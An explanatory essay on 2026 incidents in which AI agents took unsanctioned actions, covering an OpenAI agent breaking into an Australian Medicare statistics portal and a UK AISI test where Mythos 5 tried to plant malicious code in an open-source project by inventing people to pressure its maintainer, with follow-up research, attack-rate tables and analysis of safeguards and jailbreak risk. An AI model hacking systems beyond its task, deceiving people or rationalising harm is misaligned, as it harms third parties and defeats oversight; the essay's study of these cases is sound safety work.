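In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

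Someone at the company had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, partly from emails and text messages the government gave to parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the portal that publishes Medicare statistics, where it retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

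OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or login details, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The direct damage seems to have been small, though the agent had enough control of the server to do more.

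The slow response is more worrying. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed a Medicare agency inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. An attacker who found the same flaw in the meantime could have used it before anyone in the government knew it existed.

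*How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology from OpenAI, says that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The agent lacked a public model's usual safeguards, as did the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face the following month. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive calling that attack "very weird and unprecedented". By then, OpenAI had not yet found the earlier Medicare breach.

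### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in late July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks over 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to plant malicious code in software that other people would install. It proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that their outcome depended on human vigilance.

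Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. That isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The test was also unusually permissive, because AISI had switched off the classifiers, allowed internet access and given no explicit instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the task led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but it also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed.

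Perhaps the model thought everyone involved was part of the simulation. In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the moment just before the attack, with a simulated internet, and edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on. Up to 16 edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

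After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did in three of 25 runs. A model's answers about right and wrong can therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves during a difficult task.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and they always favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For example, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Such reasoning can also mislead systems that monitor what a model is doing.

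The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the problem was peculiar to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
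| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was wrong or outside the task, which is more reassuring. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, which may partly explain their better results. Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

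### Why checks on users don't help here

The people giving the instructions in these incidents worked for OpenAI and a British government institute, and would have passed any identity check. Nobody jailbroke the models. Access controls and bans are designed to stop customers with bad intentions, so they do not prevent a model from using a harmful method to do a legitimate job.

Classifiers might have helped, since they can block an attack no matter who started it. The testers had switched them off or were using models that lacked them, so the incidents don't show that the safeguards on public products fail in this way. UK AISI knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing when it published its report. Anthropic investigated four earlier incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation but was connected to the real internet by mistake. A scan of a much larger set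 of transcripts found no others as serious.

But even an honest business recreates part of those test conditions every day if it runs an open-weight model without separate classifiers. UK AISI could end every run and isolate the machines within an hour of the alert, but if a published model turned out to share Mythos 5's tendencies, its developer couldn't recall the copies already in use.

The defences that worked in July were outside the model. A maintainer read the proposed code carefully, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. These habits also protect against human attackers, but they depend on people having time to check.

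### Few disasters and many jailbreaks

It is too early to tell from the small number of known disasters how risky the newest abilities are. By early December 2026, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about 14 weeks. Seeing no catastrophes in that time would be strong evidence against frequent, visible ones but almost no evidence about rare ones. If models like it led to one catastrophic attack a year on average (an invented rate), there would still be about a 76% chance of seeing none in the first 14 weeks. If the rate were one a week, that chance would be less than one in a million.

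Some harm also takes time to discover. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find a breach by its own agent, in its own records. A biological project could go unnoticed by outsiders for much longer, given how few of the trial's novices finished a simpler project in eight weeks.

The absence of a recorded disaster could mean that safeguards stopped one or that nobody was trying to cause one. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the biological research it blocked this year was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), so we can neither count those cases as prevented attacks nor dismiss them. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose the public to serious harm.

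Many jailbreaks do not by themselves show that the risk is high. For a jailbreak to cause harm, someone with bad intentions has to use it, get something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and carry out the rest of the crime. The 130 known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 do not show that any of this happened. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 led to the model's suspension, but in Anthropic's tests weaker models found the same flaws without a bypass.

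The laboratory trial gives a rough idea of what a jailbreak might add in biology. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 novices attempt a project and 1% would succeed using only the internet. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, 14 succeed instead of ten, so safeguards that never failed would prevent four successes. At the top of the trial's interval, they would prevent about 16. Four extra successes would matter little for an ordinary crime, but even one would be too many for a virus that could start a pandemic. Once every novice has a working jailbreak, additional jailbreaks wouldn't change these figures.

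In hacking, a broken safeguard is more likely to matter, because the model can supply the finished tool and often use it. The harm it adds still depends on what the attacker could have done without the model, which is the question behind the marginal-risk test. Investigators could start to answer it by recording, after each attack, which model the attacker used, whether it refused at any point, and whether the attacker had shown the same skill before. Until they do this routinely, much less will be known about the damage jailbreaks cause than about how many there are.
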